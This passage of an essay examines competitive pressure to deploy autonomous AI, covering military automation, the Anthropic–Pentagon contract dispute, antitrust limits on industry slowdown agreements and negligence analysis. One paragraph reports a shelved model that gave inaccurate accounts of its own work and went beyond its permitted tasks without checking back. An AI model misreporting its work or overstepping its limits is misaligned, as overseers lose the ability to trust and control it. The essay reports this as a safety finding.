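Armed forces make the competitive argument most openly. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers its last 10 kilometres in about half a minute. Many warships therefore carry guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can find, track and fire at a missile without human approval. A captain who insisted on approving every shot might lose the ship. Automated defences also make mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

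In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, applied the argument to AI in general. In a strategy for the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War (2026), he wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He gave no figures, but in the terms of the example he judged x to be below 1. He evidently considered the risk, though he may be wrong about it.

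Hegseth ordered officials to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. He also wanted AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A new board can waive any requirement that slows this work, unless it is set by statute.

Speed in war matters mostly in comparison with the enemy's. If both sides automate, they may end up with no advantage and less time to correct mistakes, which is why each gets 2 instead of 3 in the example. The missile half a minute away is a different case, because the ship needs the fast gun whether or not the enemy automates its own guns.

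### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also told officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic would not accept this without exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought current models were too unreliable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the company had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon and national security agencies were reportedly already using its Claude models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

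On 26 February 2026 Amodei turned down the government's final offer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* recounts that he promised to help the Pentagon switch smoothly to another supplier if it dropped Anthropic. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms from hostile countries.

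Other companies soon took Anthropic's place. TechRadar's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over “supply chain risk” designation* reports that OpenAI extended its contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI then had to revise wording that would have allowed the uses Anthropic had refused, and its head of robotics resigned over the deal. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

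Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to limit the military's access to AI, though OpenAI's change of wording suggests that the refusal had some influence on the terms. The dispute is also an imperfect example of competition, because Anthropic faced a single very powerful customer that could punish it as well as rivals who wanted the work.

The cost of the refusal is hard to estimate. The contract was worth at most 1.4% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the rate it reported that February, and 0.4% at the rate it reported in May. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban, so the refusal brought some benefit. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

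In a court filing quoted in Dawn's *Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military, US govt says*, the government warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of a war if it thought the military was crossing its red lines. This was a serious argument, because no commander would want to depend on a weapon that its maker could switch off. An appeals court in Washington accepted much of it in September and upheld the designation by two votes to one. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

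A judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation in August as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, and Morse expects the full appeals court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Companies under pressure

Ordinary companies are adopting agents too, though less uniformly than talk of a race suggests. In a McKinsey survey published in November 2025, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said it was experimenting with them. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, who runs the shopping-software company Shopify, told his staff to show why AI could not do a job before they asked to hire someone for it.

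Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that senior employees of several leading AI developers signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automated development of AI. Their statement is better evidence of competitive pressure than adoption alone, since even a monopoly would buy a tool that saved it money.

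Yet companies do sometimes hold back alone. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

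The fault was closely related to a selling point. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the same model was better at complex tasks and less likely to give up on them. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. Customers presumably prefer an agent that finishes the job to one that keeps stopping to ask. OpenAI gave up that advantage for a time, though Hendrycks's argument would lead us to doubt that a company would do so.

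The sacrifice was modest, however. OpenAI kept working on the underlying model, and a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). An agent that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to be cautious. The case is most encouraging for risks that a company can detect in its own tests before release.

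Microsoft states a similar preference in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, also from September, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The code would require Microsoft's models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. But THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train any model and meant a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until then, the code is evidence of what Microsoft intends, but little evidence of what the company would give up to keep pace with a rival.

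### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Each company would lose less by holding back if they all did it together. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued. The plaintiffs claim that an illegal agreement between the companies reduces the value of the subscriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

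The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. They accept that any company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. In the example with x at 0.5, a party is therefore free to hold back alone and get 0.5, the worst result in the table, but it risks a lawsuit if it arranges with its rival for both to get 3.

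The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, which takes more than showing that they said similar things in public. But a 1978 US Supreme Court ruling could help them. The court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept the dangers of competition as a defence. There is good reason to be this strict, because companies that agree to slow down for safety could also be agreeing to give customers less for their money.

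Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The legal obstacle is therefore real but probably not permanent. It applies to agreements between companies, not to rules that a government imposes on all of them.

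### Negligence, recklessness or neither?

Someone who weighs a risk and accepts it may still be negligent, because people can deliberately take less than reasonable care.

A party that keeps human approval gives up one point, whatever its rival does. If it automates, the two sides together lose an expected 2x. Automating is therefore negligent by Hand's test if 2x is greater than 1, which means x is above 0.5. But automating benefits the party as long as x is below 1. If x is between 0.5 and 1, a party that automates is acting rationally in its own interest and negligently by Hand's test, because it ignores the half of the expected loss that falls on its rival. If eight other countries would each lose x as well, automating becomes negligent once x passes 0.1.

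American tort law calls conduct *reckless* if a person knows of a danger and omits a precaution whose burden is so small relative to the danger that omitting it shows indifference to the harm. Knowing about the risk is not enough, since a surgeon who operates on a weak heart knows that the patient may die. With ten countries exposed and x at 0.9, automating would gain one party a point while the ten together lost nine, so a charge of recklessness would be reasonable. If x were 0.01, the choice would be neither reckless nor negligent, but it could still lead to a catastrophe.

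The third reply shows that an AI catastrophe need not begin with an oversight. It gives weaker support to the claim that nobody would be at fault. The objector can still call many of these choices negligent, but the usual advice to pay more attention would not change them.

Whether a competitor can fairly excuse giving AI access by saying "they would have done it anyway" depends on how the risks combine. If each party that gives access adds its own risk, a party that refuses reduces the expected harm to everyone, so its rivals' behaviour is no excuse. If one party giving access is enough to cause the disaster, a party that refuses while its rivals go ahead loses the benefit of access and prevents nothing. Most of the blame then belongs to whoever could have restricted all the parties at once.

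The same distinction applies to developers who warn that AI could kill everyone but keep building it. If they think x is large, they can defend building it only by arguing that the danger would come anyway, or that it is smaller with them in the lead. Either may be true, but both are claims about their rivals, and outsiders can ask them for evidence.

### Who could change the rules

The economist Thomas Schelling described a milder version of this problem in 1973. Ice hockey players knew the danger of playing without helmets but did it anyway, because a helmet put a player at a slight disadvantage if the others didn't wear one. Many would have voted for a rule that made everyone wear one. In 1979 the National Hockey League began requiring helmets for new players.

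A rule can work the same way for the two rivals. Suppose a regulator fines any party that automates. With x at 0.5, a fine of just over half a point makes automating the worse choice, so both parties keep human approval and get 3 instead of 1. Neither pays the fine, and both have a selfish reason to want it. A legislature could do this for companies in its own country. If it understood the danger and did nothing, it would bear much of the blame, and a company that had lobbied against the rule would share that blame.

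No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, so they have to agree on rules, as they did in 2024 for the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each then has to find a way to check that the other complies. This is harder for software than for missiles, which satellites can count in their silos.

Hegseth's department believes it is racing against other armed forces, but it also sets the terms for every American company that wants to sell it AI. It could have written Anthropic's two exceptions into all its contracts, so that no supplier would have lost business to another by insisting on them. Instead, it chose "any lawful use". Those terms do not require anyone to remove human approval, but suppliers can no longer insist on it.
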